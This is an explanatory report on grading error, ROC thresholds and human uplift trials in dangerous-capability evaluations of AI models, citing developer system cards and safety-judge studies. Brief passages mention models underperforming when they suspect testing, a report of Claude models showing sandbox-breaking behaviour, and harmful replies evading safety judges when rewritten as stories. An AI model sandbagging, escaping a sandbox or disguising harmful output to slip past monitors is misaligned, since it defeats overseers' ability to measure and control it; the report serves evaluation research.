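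To estimate θ², an evaluator can have some answers graded twice. The usual summary is reliability, which *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* defines as the variance of the error-free measure divided by the variance of the observed one. In the example it is 1/1.5, or 0.67. The evaluator has to calculate it separately for dangerous and harmless answers, because pooling equal numbers of each would include the gap between the groups in the true variation and raise the figure to 0.80. On a scale from 0 to 10 the formula is only a rough guide, since a grader can only err upwards on an answer that deserves a 0.

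Rosner and colleagues analyzed a urine marker of poor kidney function in 1,209 women, most of whom had given repeat samples. Correcting for measurement error raised the AUC from 0.589 to 0.618 and widened the 95% interval from 0.537–0.640 to 0.549–0.684. The corrected AUC describes how the marker would perform if it were measured without error, which nobody can do in practice. An evaluator who will flag answers on single marks should therefore report the observed AUC, and use the corrected one to judge whether more accurate marks are worth obtaining.

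### What averaging recovers

Averaging k independent gradings divides the error variance by k. But any error that all the graders share, perhaps because they misread the same technical term, stays in the average.

| Gradings averaged | AUC if all the error is independent | AUC if graders share half the error variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.876 | 0.876 |
| 2 | 0.897 | 0.886 |
| 4 | 0.909 | 0.891 |
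| 10 | 0.916 | 0.895 |
| Unlimited | 0.921 | 0.897 |

The second grading helps most. Running one automated grader ten times will probably give results like those in the right-hand column, because the runs share the same training and instructions.

Averaging several marks per answer also changes the correct threshold. A threshold with a 5% false-positive rate on nearly error-free averages has a 9% rate on single marks, because single marks are more spread out. The evaluator should therefore choose the threshold using the same number of marks per answer as in actual use.

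Marking one answer several times is different from asking the model for several answers. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) put 876 harmful requests to four small models 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the replies are. An automated judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply had the same label as the majority of the 20 for 92.5% of requests, so one try would misclassify about one request in 13. With the temperature fixed, a single reply matched the majority of five 98.7% of the time at 0 and 90.3% of the time at 1.

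Most of this variation probably came from the model, not the judge. Larsen found that a second judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave different labels to exactly identical replies in 0.44% of pairs from Llama and 3.61% from Qwen 2.5. Grading the same reply more times would reduce the judge's noise but not the variation in what the model writes.

### Stricter and more lenient graders

If a grader adds one point to every mark, the ranking of the answers and the ROC curve stay the same, but the old threshold becomes wrong. In the invented data, adding a point to all 48 marks leaves the AUC at 0.934. At a threshold of 4, the sensitivity stays at 7/8, but the false-positive rate rises from 12.5% to 22.5%. At a prevalence of 1%, that means about 2,230 false alarms in 10,000 answers instead of about 1,240. If the grader takes off a point, the same threshold catches only six of the eight dangerous answers.

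Fosgate's simulation had the same pattern. Shifting all the raw readings up or down by 0.1, on top of the smaller random error, left the AUC at 0.959, but the typical number of uninfected animals above a fixed cutoff was 6 after one shift and 13 after the other. An automated grader can also rank conversations well while scoring them too high. In *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a Gemini model scored 100 synthetic chatbot conversations 0.17 too high on average on a 0-to-1 scale, while the rank correlation with the reference scores was 0.81.

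Changing a grader's instructions may be enough to change how harshly it grades. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote twelve prompts for one automated judge, all with the same definition of harm. Each prompt was used to grade six models' replies to the 400 requests in HarmBench, a public test of harmful behaviour. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies that the judge labelled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. A rule that flagged any model above 20% would have cleared DeepSeek V3 under three of the twelve prompts. Changes in surface wording alone accounted for swings of up to 20.1 percentage points.

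The ranking of the six models was more stable, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.89 between prompts, where 1 means identical rankings. Zhang had no human labels for these replies, so the experiment can't show which prompt was right. A second experiment makes it easy to mistake the effect of a prompt for that of a judge. GLM-5 as judge called 14.2% of replies harmful, compared with 7.9% for Claude Sonnet, but GLM-5 received only the four prompts that had made Sonnet strictest in the first experiment. Sonnet had averaged about 17% with those prompts.

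Severity can also drift over time. Human graders may get used to alarming material, and a company may update the model behind an automated grader without changing its name. An evaluator can check for drift by having a fixed set of answers marked again at intervals. If the random error in a mark has a standard deviation of one point, the average change over 30 such answers has a standard error of about 0.26 points. The evaluator would then detect a drift of three-quarters of a point about 80% of the time.

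If a new grader replaces an old one, the evaluator has to convert the threshold. *A Flexible Method for Diagnostic Accuracy with Biomarker Measurement Error* models two measures of the same quantity that differ in offset and scale:

old mark = true score + error

new mark = α₀ + α₁ × true score + error

An old threshold of c then corresponds to α₀ + α₁c. Fitting an ordinary regression line to answers that both graders marked would underestimate α₁, because random error in the old marks multiplies the slope by the reliability of those marks. If the reliability is 0.8, a true slope of 1 will be estimated as 0.8.

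### Errors that depend on style or topic

Zhang's prompts changed the share of replies judged harmful by up to 39.6 percentage points for copyright requests but by only 4.3 for chemical and biological requests. When grading errors depend on the kind of answer, they change the ranking of answers and therefore the curve.

The grader in the example with an AUC of 0.921 might mark stories 1.5 points too low. If half the answers in each group are stories, the AUC is still 0.921 among stories and among plain answers, but 0.869 for all answers together. A threshold with a 5% false-positive rate on plain answers catches 64% of the dangerous plain answers but only 13% of the dangerous stories. If every grader marks stories down in this way, averaging their scores won't correct the error.

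In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four automated safety judges for this on 100 replies, half of which a majority of three human annotators had labelled unsafe. A language model rewrote the replies as bullet points, as news and as stories. Human annotators then labelled the rewritten replies, and their labels matched the original ones at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had kept the harmful content. The table compares the original replies with the stories.

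| Judge | Unsafe replies missed, original | Unsafe replies missed, as stories | False-positive rate, original | False-positive rate, as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| LLaMA Guard | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

Later papers, including Zhang's and *Reliable to Expressive* (Lim, Choi and Kim, 2026), often quote a jump of up to 0.24 in the false-negative rate. This figure is the HarmBench judge's result on stories, a net change of 12 replies out of 50. It is the largest of twelve comparisons, so it probably overstates the jump for a typical judge and style. Chance alone is unlikely to explain it, since the 95% interval is roughly 12 to 36 percentage points if no reply changed in the other direction.

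Part of the jump looks like a shift towards leniency, because the false-positive rate also fell. A shift doesn't explain all of it, because under the equal-variance normal model the judge's two error rates imply a separation of 1.95 standard deviations on the original replies but only 1.44 on the stories. This calculation depends on the assumed shape of the curves, since the judges' yes-or-no verdicts give only one point on each.

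Lim and colleagues tested judges on the same 520 labelled replies about financial misconduct under three rubrics, or sets of written grading criteria. The accuracy of Llama-Guard-3-8B ranged from 59.6% to 84.2% across the rubrics, while a judge they had trained for consistency stayed between 94.1% and 94.9%. But the rubrics tested for different things, such as whether a reply breaks a stated policy or helps an attacker, and Lim and colleagues used the same labels for all three. A judge that applied each rubric correctly might therefore lose accuracy.

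A grader's verdicts can also be consistent because the rubric isn't affecting them. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 automated graders and found that their evaluations seldom changed when the definition of safety they were given differed from their prior one. An evaluator who rewrites a capability threshold should therefore test the grader on some answers whose correct label changes under the new wording.

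### How close automated graders come to experts

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of getting a language model to grade with a rubric:

- giving it the experts' rubric in a single prompt
- having a model rewrite the rubric first (metaprompting)
- checking each item on a list separately
- splitting the rubric into weighted sub-criteria
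- searching automatically for a better prompt with a program called DSPy

The methods were tested on 235 school essays, 482 replies to HarmBench requests, 48 answers to specialised biology questions, and 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA. Experts or trained annotators had graded all of them. The table gives the average gap between GPT-4.1's grades and the experts' grades, as a share of the scale. Checking items suited the two biology tests, and using sub-criteria suited the essays and HarmBench replies, so these two methods share a column.

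| Test | Single rubric | Items or sub-criteria | Metaprompting | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| HarmBench | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.436 | 0.469 |
| Biology questions | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.122 |
| DNA orders | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.133 | 0.188 |

The single rubric was best or nearly best on every test, though some smaller models did better on the biology questions when they checked items separately. In a pilot with three non-experts per test, GPT-4.1 with the single rubric was about 3 percentage points closer to the experts on essays than the non-experts were. It was also closer on biology, but that difference was not significant once the analysis accounted for differences between graders.

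The average distance is not enough to choose a threshold, because constant and random errors have different effects. A distance of 0.12 is 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10. If the grader is always 1.2 points too high, the AUC doesn't change, and raising the threshold by 1.2 points corrects the error. If the error is random and normal, adding it to the invented marks would lower the binormal AUC from 0.938 to about 0.90. *Skewed Score* (2025) presents a Bayesian model that estimates graders' biases and the differences between items together, but demonstrates it only on simulated data.

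A grader can have a modest average error and no ability to detect danger. On the DNA orders, four of the five models had the same error with DSPy, 0.188, as would happen if they all gave every record the same mark. In the invented data, giving all 48 answers a 1 would produce an average error of 0.20 and an AUC of 0.5. Most answers are harmless and score near the bottom, so a constant low mark is always close to their correct score. An evaluator should ask for the grader's errors on dangerous answers separately.

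Dev and colleagues suggest that incorrect expert labels and ambiguous questions may prevent their tests from measuring further improvement. For the DNA orders, only one expert graded each record, so the measured error includes that expert's mistakes.

### Wrong labels

In the invented data, a panel of specialists labeled eight answers dangerous. At a threshold of 4, the grader missed only one of them, which scored 2. If that answer is actually harmless, the sensitivity rises from 7/8 to 7/7, or 12.5 percentage points, and the AUC rises from 0.934 to 0.967. If the panel instead overlooked a dangerous answer that scored 0, the sensitivity falls from 7/8 to 7/9, or almost 10 points. In both cases the false-positive rate changes by less than half a point.

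It is tempting to recheck only the answers on which the grader and the panel disagree. Every correction then makes the grader look better, while dangerous labels that are wrong but match a high mark go unnoticed. A fairer check covers all the positives and a random sample of the negatives, and the specialists who carry it out should not see the grader's marks. (As with imperfect diagnoses in medicine, a grader that repeats the panel's mistakes looks more accurate than it is.)

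### Agreement between experts

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of answers to which two people give the same label, but this can be high by chance when most answers are harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Larsen's two judges gave the same label to 89.1% of about 35,000 replies. Judges who assigned labels at random, in the same proportions, would have agreed on 71.2%, so κ is 0.179/0.288 = 0.62. Agreement was weaker on full compliance, the rarest category. Of the 2,915 replies that Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled as full compliance, the other judge gave that label to only 1,417. Haiku gave the more serious label in about four-fifths of all disagreements, so much of the disagreement came from Haiku judging more severely.

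Kappa (κ) also depends on prevalence. Two specialists who are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 90.5% of answers. Their κ is 0.81 if half the answers are dangerous but 0.14 if 1% are. An evaluator should therefore publish the full table of labels along with κ.

In *Autorubric*, the grader matched the reference label exactly for only 38% to 58% of the marks on the four ordered criteria, but was within one step for 85% to 93%. Weighted kappa penalises one-step errors less than larger ones, but they still matter to an evaluator when they move a mark across the threshold, as when regrading one answer raised the best threshold in the invented data from 4 to 5.

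Low agreement between annotators limits what any test of a grader can show, and even high agreement doesn't prove that the labels are correct. Rao and Callison-Burch recorded a second annotation for 50 of their 100 conversations, and its average κ with the reference labels was 0.69. When a grader disagrees with such labels, the error may be in the labels.

Double grading, in which two specialists grade each answer, can correct many errors when a third specialist settles the disagreements (adjudication). If each specialist is wrong about 5% of answers, independently of the others, adjudication reduces the error rate to about 0.7%. The chance that at least one of eight dangerous answers is mislabelled falls from 34% to 6%. Among 40 harmless answers, the expected number wrongly labelled dangerous falls from 2 to 0.3. The third specialist has to grade fewer than one answer in ten.

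Adjudication can't correct a label that the first two specialists both got wrong, because the answer never goes to the third. If the specialists all make the same mistake on 2% of dangerous answers, there is still at least a 15% chance that one or more of the eight labels is wrong.

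## How AI developers and evaluators set thresholds, and on how much data

Evaluators have very few models that they know to be above or below a capability threshold. Developers therefore decide whether a new model has crossed one by comparing it with human experts, existing software or models they have already judged.

### Where the numbers come from

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model. In its 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the AI developer Anthropic states score thresholds for five sets of biological tests and calls them benchmarks of notable capability.

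| Test | Score threshold | Source of the threshold | Size of the test | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning how to acquire a pathogen | Above 0.80 | No reason given with the results | 2 long tasks | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | At least 0.221 | Average score of human experts | Not given with the results | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | All 5 criteria met for all 10 pathogens | Complete success | 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |
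| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | Mean above the 75th percentile of humans, then above the best human | 57 human participants | 8 attempts | Above the 75th percentile |
| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | Mean AUC above that of an existing program | The program ESM-2 | 1,000 sequences, 8 attempts | Above the program |

Anthropic does not say it set any of these thresholds by comparing models known to be dangerous with models known to be safe. The AUC in the last row doesn't compare such models either. Its positive cases are virus shells that assemble in the laboratory, so it measures how well Claude predicts which shells assemble, not how well the test detects dangerous models.

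A human baseline also has sampling error. Dyno Therapeutics, the company behind the RNA test, has given it to 57 people since 2018. If they are a random sample of skilled candidates, the 95% interval for the 75th percentile of all such candidates runs from the 22nd highest to the 8th highest of the 57 scores, or from about the 63rd to the 88th percentile of the people tested. The best human score is even less stable as a standard, because it can only rise as more people take the test.

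Anthropic compares these human scores with the mean of the model's eight attempts. On the prediction part of the test, the mean was above the humans' 90th percentile, and one attempt scored higher than all 57 humans. Someone misusing the model could also run it eight times. If they could tell which attempt was best, the mean would understate the help they get.

The 0.81 on one of the pathogen tasks is barely above the threshold. If the standard error of that score were 0.03 (an assumed figure), a repeat of the test would give 0.80 or lower about 40% of the time. On the virology questions, recent models score so far above the threshold that it no longer separates them. Anthropic updated the software for this test, which moved Claude Opus 5 from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59. The update reversed their order, but all four scores are more than twice the experts' average.

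Anthropic warns that the DNA test's automatic scoring may reject some workable designs and pass others that would not produce a functioning virus, and it plans to stop reporting the test.

Several of the scores also come from an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards, because refusals would have lowered the results. A model may also underperform for less visible reasons, such as suspecting that it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the latest Claude models suspected this more often than other recent models did.

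### Ruling a capability in or out

Developers use scores both to rule out a dangerous capability and to rule one in, and each use needs its own threshold. The rule-out threshold is set so low that a dangerous model would hardly ever score below it, so a model that does can be cleared. The rule-in threshold is set so high that a harmless model would hardly ever reach it. On the ROC curve, a rule-out threshold is a point with high sensitivity, and a rule-in threshold is a point with a low false-positive rate.

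In the invented data, no dangerous answer scored below 2 and no harmless answer scored above 8. An evaluator who trusted this small sample could treat answers scoring below 2 as harmless and answers scoring 9 or more as dangerous. That would classify 28 of the 48 answers and leave 20 undecided, six of them dangerous.

Without labelled models, a developer has to justify a rule-out threshold by argument. Anthropic calls its RNA and virus-shell tests early indicators that are "necessary but insufficient". If designing biological sequences is a necessary step towards a new weapon, a developer can rule out a model that can't do it. Success at this step doesn't show that a model has the dangerous capability, because it may fail at other steps.

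Suppose 95% of dangerous models would pass such a test, but so would 60% of safe ones. Someone who starts with even odds would put the chance of danger at 61% after a pass and 11% after a failure. The failure is much more informative, but only if a model must be able to do the tested step to be dangerous. That might not be true if a user can get the same help elsewhere. The virus-shell test compares Claude with publicly available software, so a model that fails it may still be useful to someone who has that software.

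Evaluators can set the score threshold below the level that worries them, to get a warning in time. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing both at the critical level and within some margin of it. Google DeepMind calls its lower thresholds alert thresholds. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but not the capability threshold itself. A larger margin gives more time to prepare safeguards but causes more false alarms.

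### When a developer cannot rule a capability out

If a model's results fall between the two thresholds, the developer must choose which error to risk. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes an early example. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would give the kind of help with weapons covered by ASL-3, a tier of its safety policy, and released the model with that tier's safeguards. A developer that does this in effect flags every model above the rule-out threshold.

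Anthropic's current policy has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Much of the reasoning relies on comparisons with earlier models. When assessing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold. It treated Mythos 5.1 as CB-1 because that model was generally more capable than others it had already treated as CB-1 out of caution. For CB-2, Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only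 modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model from being classed as CB-2.

These weaknesses included a lack of new ideas, overly optimistic plans and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic nevertheless restricted access to some biological research capabilities in both models, which reduces the harm if the CB-2 verdict is wrong.

Comparing a new model with one already assessed works best when the new model is clearly weaker. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 was below its threshold for automated AI research because the model did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test. This method doesn't need a numerical threshold, but the tests must rank the models correctly. If Anthropic misjudged Mythos 5, it may have misjudged Sonnet 5 for the same reason.

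Comparing each new model only with the previous one can also hide gradual change. Suppose each new model is 0.4 levels more dangerous than the last on a scale from 0 to 10, and the developer considers anything under half a level a modest difference. After five releases, the models have moved up two levels, though each comparison showed only a modest difference. Comparing every new model with the same earlier model would reveal the trend. Anthropic's list of disqualifying weaknesses also offers some protection, because the developer would lose its main argument for clearing a model that no longer had them.

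These verdicts would make a poor reference standard for an ROC curve, because they depend partly on the tests under study and because a model that Anthropic treats as CB-1 out of caution is not a confirmed positive. The definitions also change, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists revisions to the capability thresholds for automated AI research and for new weapons.

OpenAI's policy defines the Critical level of cyber capability in words. A model can reach it by finding previously unknown flaws and turning them into working attacks on many well-protected critical systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal. In August 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that preliminary results were strong enough that it could not rule out this level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September,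 states that Astra meets the threshold. OpenAI planned to limit the most advanced cyber capabilities to a group of testers at first.

Evaluators can establish cyber capabilities more directly than biological ones. Finding a new flaw and exploiting it on a test system is close to the capability itself, but nobody will build a biological weapon to check a model's plan for one. The cyber threshold still refers to "many" well-protected systems without giving a number, and Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at this level. One positive case provides almost no evidence of how well a test detects others. If the test flags that case, the exact 95% confidence interval for the test's sensitivity runs from 2.5% to 100%.

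### Three runs out of ten, then six

The UK AI Security Institute tested two checkpoints (versions saved at different points in development) of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, on a simulated attack on a computer network. The earlier checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs and the later one in 6 of 10.

The observed success rate doubles from 3 of 10 at the first checkpoint to 6 of 10 at the second, but the exact 95% intervals are wide, at about 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, a difference at least this large would arise about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.37).

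Ten runs of each checkpoint are far too few to show whether the two were equally capable. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, Fisher's test at the usual 5% level would detect the difference only about 12% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would take almost 50 runs of each checkpoint.

If the evaluator flags any checkpoint that completes the attack in at least half of its runs, it would flag the later checkpoint but not the earlier one. Even if both had the same true success rate of 45%, the average of the two results, they would get different verdicts about half the time.

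The difference hardly matters when a decision depends only on whether the model can carry out the attack at all. Three successes are enough to show that the earlier checkpoint can. An attacker who can try five times, with independent attempts and no penalty for failure, would succeed at least once 83% of the time if each attempt has a 30% chance of success, and 99% of the time if each has a 60% chance. Even at 7%, the bottom of the first interval, the attacker would succeed at least once 30% of the time.

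As with repeated answers to one prompt, more runs would narrow both intervals but would still describe only this network.

### Measuring how difficult a task a model can do

Instead of counting successes on one task, an evaluator can use many tasks of different difficulty and find the point where the model starts to fail. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. Its time horizon is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR fits a logistic curve, which has the form

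P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × log₂(horizon / task length)))

The parameter β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 0.6, doubling a task's length cuts the odds of success by 45%. The model then succeeds 80% of the time on tasks one-fifth as long as its horizon, and 10% of the time on tasks nearly 13 times as long.

For Mythos Preview, METR's 95% interval for the time horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few tasks long enough for the model to fail. Successes on short tasks show only that the horizon is longer than those tasks, so the estimate depends heavily on the few longest ones.

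Suppose five tasks take people 32 hours each, β is known to be 0.6, and the shorter tasks add no information. The estimated horizon is 20 hours if the model completes two of the five, and 51 hours if it completes one more.

An interval that wide also makes it hard to set an early-warning margin. From 8.5 to 55 hours is about 2.7 doublings, or almost eleven months of progress if horizons doubled every four months. At that rate, an evaluator who considered a horizon of 40 hours dangerous and wanted four months' warning would set the alarm at 20 hours. The interval for Mythos Preview includes both numbers, so the evaluator couldn't tell whether the model was below the alarm, between the two or already past the dangerous level.

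The security company Irregular uses a similar curve without assuming a formula for it. In its *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, the evaluator sorts tasks by difficulty level, runs the model on each task several times and plots the success rate at each level. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a success rate fixed in advance, such as 10%.

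A crossing point of 10% is more cautious than METR's 50%, because it credits the model with tasks it usually fails. But low rates are hard to measure. With ten runs at a level, a model whose true success rate is 10% will fail every run 35% of the time. If it succeeds once, the exact 95% interval for the rate runs from 0.3% to 45%. Irregular's article gives no sample sizes or intervals, so evaluators who use the method have to work out how many tasks and runs they need.

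Neither curve is an ROC curve, although all three are plots from which one can read off a threshold.

| | ROC curve | Difficulty curve |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Models or outputs known to be positive or negative | Tasks of known difficulty |
| Horizontal axis | False-positive rate | Difficulty |
| Vertical axis | Sensitivity | One model's success rate |
| Choice of a point | Determines which cases to flag | Determines what level of success counts as being able to do a task |

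METR's 50% and Irregular's 10% are the rates at which models succeed at tasks, not the rates at which evaluators misjudge whether a model is dangerous. An evaluator who measured a model's horizon precisely at 30 hours would still not know what share of dangerous models, or of harmless ones, have horizons at least that long. To draw an ROC curve from horizons, the evaluator would need to measure them for many models already known to be dangerous or harmless.

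Without such models, someone has to decide which difficulty is dangerous by working out what an attacker would need. Irregular treats this as a separate step. It also notes that there are usually several combinations of capabilities that would let an attack succeed, and that a model poses the risk if it has every capability in any one of them. For instance, a model that could only write deceptive emails could not attack a large company's network unaided.

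Measurement errors accumulate when an attack requires several capabilities. If it requires three, and independent tests each detect one of them 80% of the time, the tests will detect all three only 51% of the time. An evaluator who waits for every test to reach its threshold would miss nearly half of the models that can carry out the attack.

### Fixed thresholds or expert judgement

Gekker and colleagues argue that evaluators should agree on capability thresholds while designing a test rather than debate them after seeing the results. They want thresholds that are convenient to measure, closely tied to a particular threat and clear enough for experts to agree on whether a model has exceeded them. A threshold may be a test score or a description that experts can recognise, such as "high-school level".

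Setting the threshold before seeing the scores matters because someone who sets it afterward can usually find one that gives the verdict they want, and a developer with a product to release has an interest in the verdict. Setting it first also lets outsiders check whether the developer kept to it.

In *Claude Opus 5*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated, meaning that models had become too capable for the tests to measure, and that the company was "going on vibes". Mowshowitz (2026) returned to the subject in November, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic had again decided that its newest model had not reached CB-2, and he asked what higher number would have changed the decision. The question is fair, because if no result could have changed the decision, it didn't depend on the tests.

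Anthropic replies, in effect, that its automated tests are necessary but can't decide the matter alone, because they measure narrow tasks chosen to bring out particular skills and may not capture how useful a model is in research generally. The scores support this. A rule that declared any model dangerous once it beat the experts' average on virology questions would not distinguish between the recent models, and a rule based on the DNA test would rely on scoring that Anthropic itself distrusts. Nobody knows the error rates of either rule, because no models have been labelled dangerous or safe.

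The evidence from experts is also thin. Anthropic asked specialists to rate the help they got from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 3 is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist and 4 to consulting a world-leading expert. Two of the three chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. The median among the biology experts was 2. Anthropic notes that no expert has yet given a model a 4. But even if one in five qualified chemists would give a 4, a panel of three would include none of them 51% of the time.

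In another exercise, five teams planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. Each team had a biologist and a specialist in using language models. The biologists were plant-disease specialists on two teams and general microbiologists on the other three. The graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. But with so few teams, even a ranking with both plant-disease teams ahead of the other three would occur by chance one time in ten.

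For automated AI research, judgement has largely replaced task scores. Anthropic's models meet its threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically speeds up AI progress. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well above the mark on one test that Anthropic equated with about 40 hours of expert work, and Anthropic based its verdict on autonomy mainly on impressions and a survey of 16 people. By the time of Mythos 5.1, recent models had beaten the highest human baselines on many of the automated tests, and Anthropic did not run the tests on it. Anthropic relied on its staff's experience with the model and on internal measures, which did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

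A doubling is a definite number, but outsiders can't check many of the measures because Anthropic removed them from the public version of its risk report. Anthropic also publishes a score that combines many benchmarks, and it looks for signs of acceleration in the score's trend. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, with a 95% interval from 158.2 to 169.0. Mowshowitz reports 162.1 for Opus 5 and 161 for Claude Fable 5, so the differences between these models are much smaller than the uncertainty in Mythos 5.1's score.

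Outside evaluators can check developers' conclusions, but they have limited time. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days to assess its effect on AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic said the findings were consistent with its own conclusion, but METR said it had not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

The two sides are closer than they seem. Gekker and colleagues allow thresholds to be stated in words, and in their worked example experts analyse the results before deciding. A developer can also set the criteria for expert judgement in advance by writing down which findings would change the verdict, such as two independent specialists receiving a workable idea that they consider new. Using a score with unknown error rates to trigger a closer look is easier to defend than using it to reach a verdict. A false alarm at that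 stage leads only to some extra testing, so the developer can set the threshold low.

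## Human trials as a check on capability scores

An evaluator can't check a score threshold by using another written test to label models dangerous or safe. A model may answer questions about viruses better than virologists do and still give a beginner little practical help in a laboratory. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns that kind of help.

A randomised uplift trial directly measures uplift, the improvement in a person's performance at a task that comes from access to an AI model. Researchers randomly assign participants to work either with the model or with only ordinary tools, such as a search engine, and then compare the two groups' results.

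Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so even the best trial uses a safe substitute task. Like an imperfect diagnosis in medicine, the trial is only the closest available approximation to a reference standard. Its result also applies only to people like the participants. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from a Washington research institute, points out that the same model can create very different risks for a novice, a trained expert and a state. A model could therefore be a negative case for undergraduates and a positive case for virologists.

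### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus, using harmless materials. Of these, 76 had only the internet, while the other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Everyone had up to 39 four-hour sessions and received goals but no instructions.

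Laboratory instruments measured the results, and the staff who assessed them did not know which group a sample came from. Grading error therefore matters less here than when experts mark a written plan. The trial still needed score thresholds for success. After the trial, but before learning who was in which group, the researchers lowered one of them to a fifth of its original value because of limits on the materials they had supplied.

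The main outcome, which the researchers chose beforehand, was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Because the ratio is based on only nine completions, one more with AI and one fewer without would have raised it to 1.23.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The two intervals have the same upper limit by coincidence. The estimate suggests a modest benefit but is also compatible with no benefit.

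The researchers also recorded how far each person got, which gives some information about the 144 who did not finish the core tasks. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who drops out at an early step is also missing from the later ones. In a model that accounted for the order of the steps, the estimated probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

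### What effect the trial could have detected

Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. For a difference that large, about 75 people per group give a 90% chance of a significant result. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 12% and 27%, and both predictions were far too high.

The internet group had five completions, so the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result on the trial's one-sided Fisher's exact test at the 5% level. That is a rate of 17%, or 2.6 times the rate without AI. The researchers calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial would have needed about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%.

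If AI had made completion five times as likely, about 25 of the 77 would have finished, and the trial would almost certainly have detected the difference. The trial is therefore good evidence against a fivefold uplift for novices using mid-2025 models, but poor evidence about a doubling.

### Larger effects on written tasks

Models of the same generation helped novices much more when the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study was less well controlled than the laboratory trial. Ten participants did many tasks each and alternated between having AI and not having it, so their order was not randomized, and a few participants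 found some of the questions online.

The researchers had scores from experts working without AI on four of the problem sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. Anthropic's threshold for virology questions is also an average expert score. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on such questions, so Anthropic's threshold would have flagged it. The flag seems right given the results of the written trial, but the laboratory results point to a false alarm, at least if only a fivefold uplift counts as dangerous.

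CSIS describes another study with a similar contrast, in which non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol. Odds exaggerate the effect when success is common. If 30% succeed without AI, 4.7 times the odds means 67% succeed with it, which is only 2.2 times as many.

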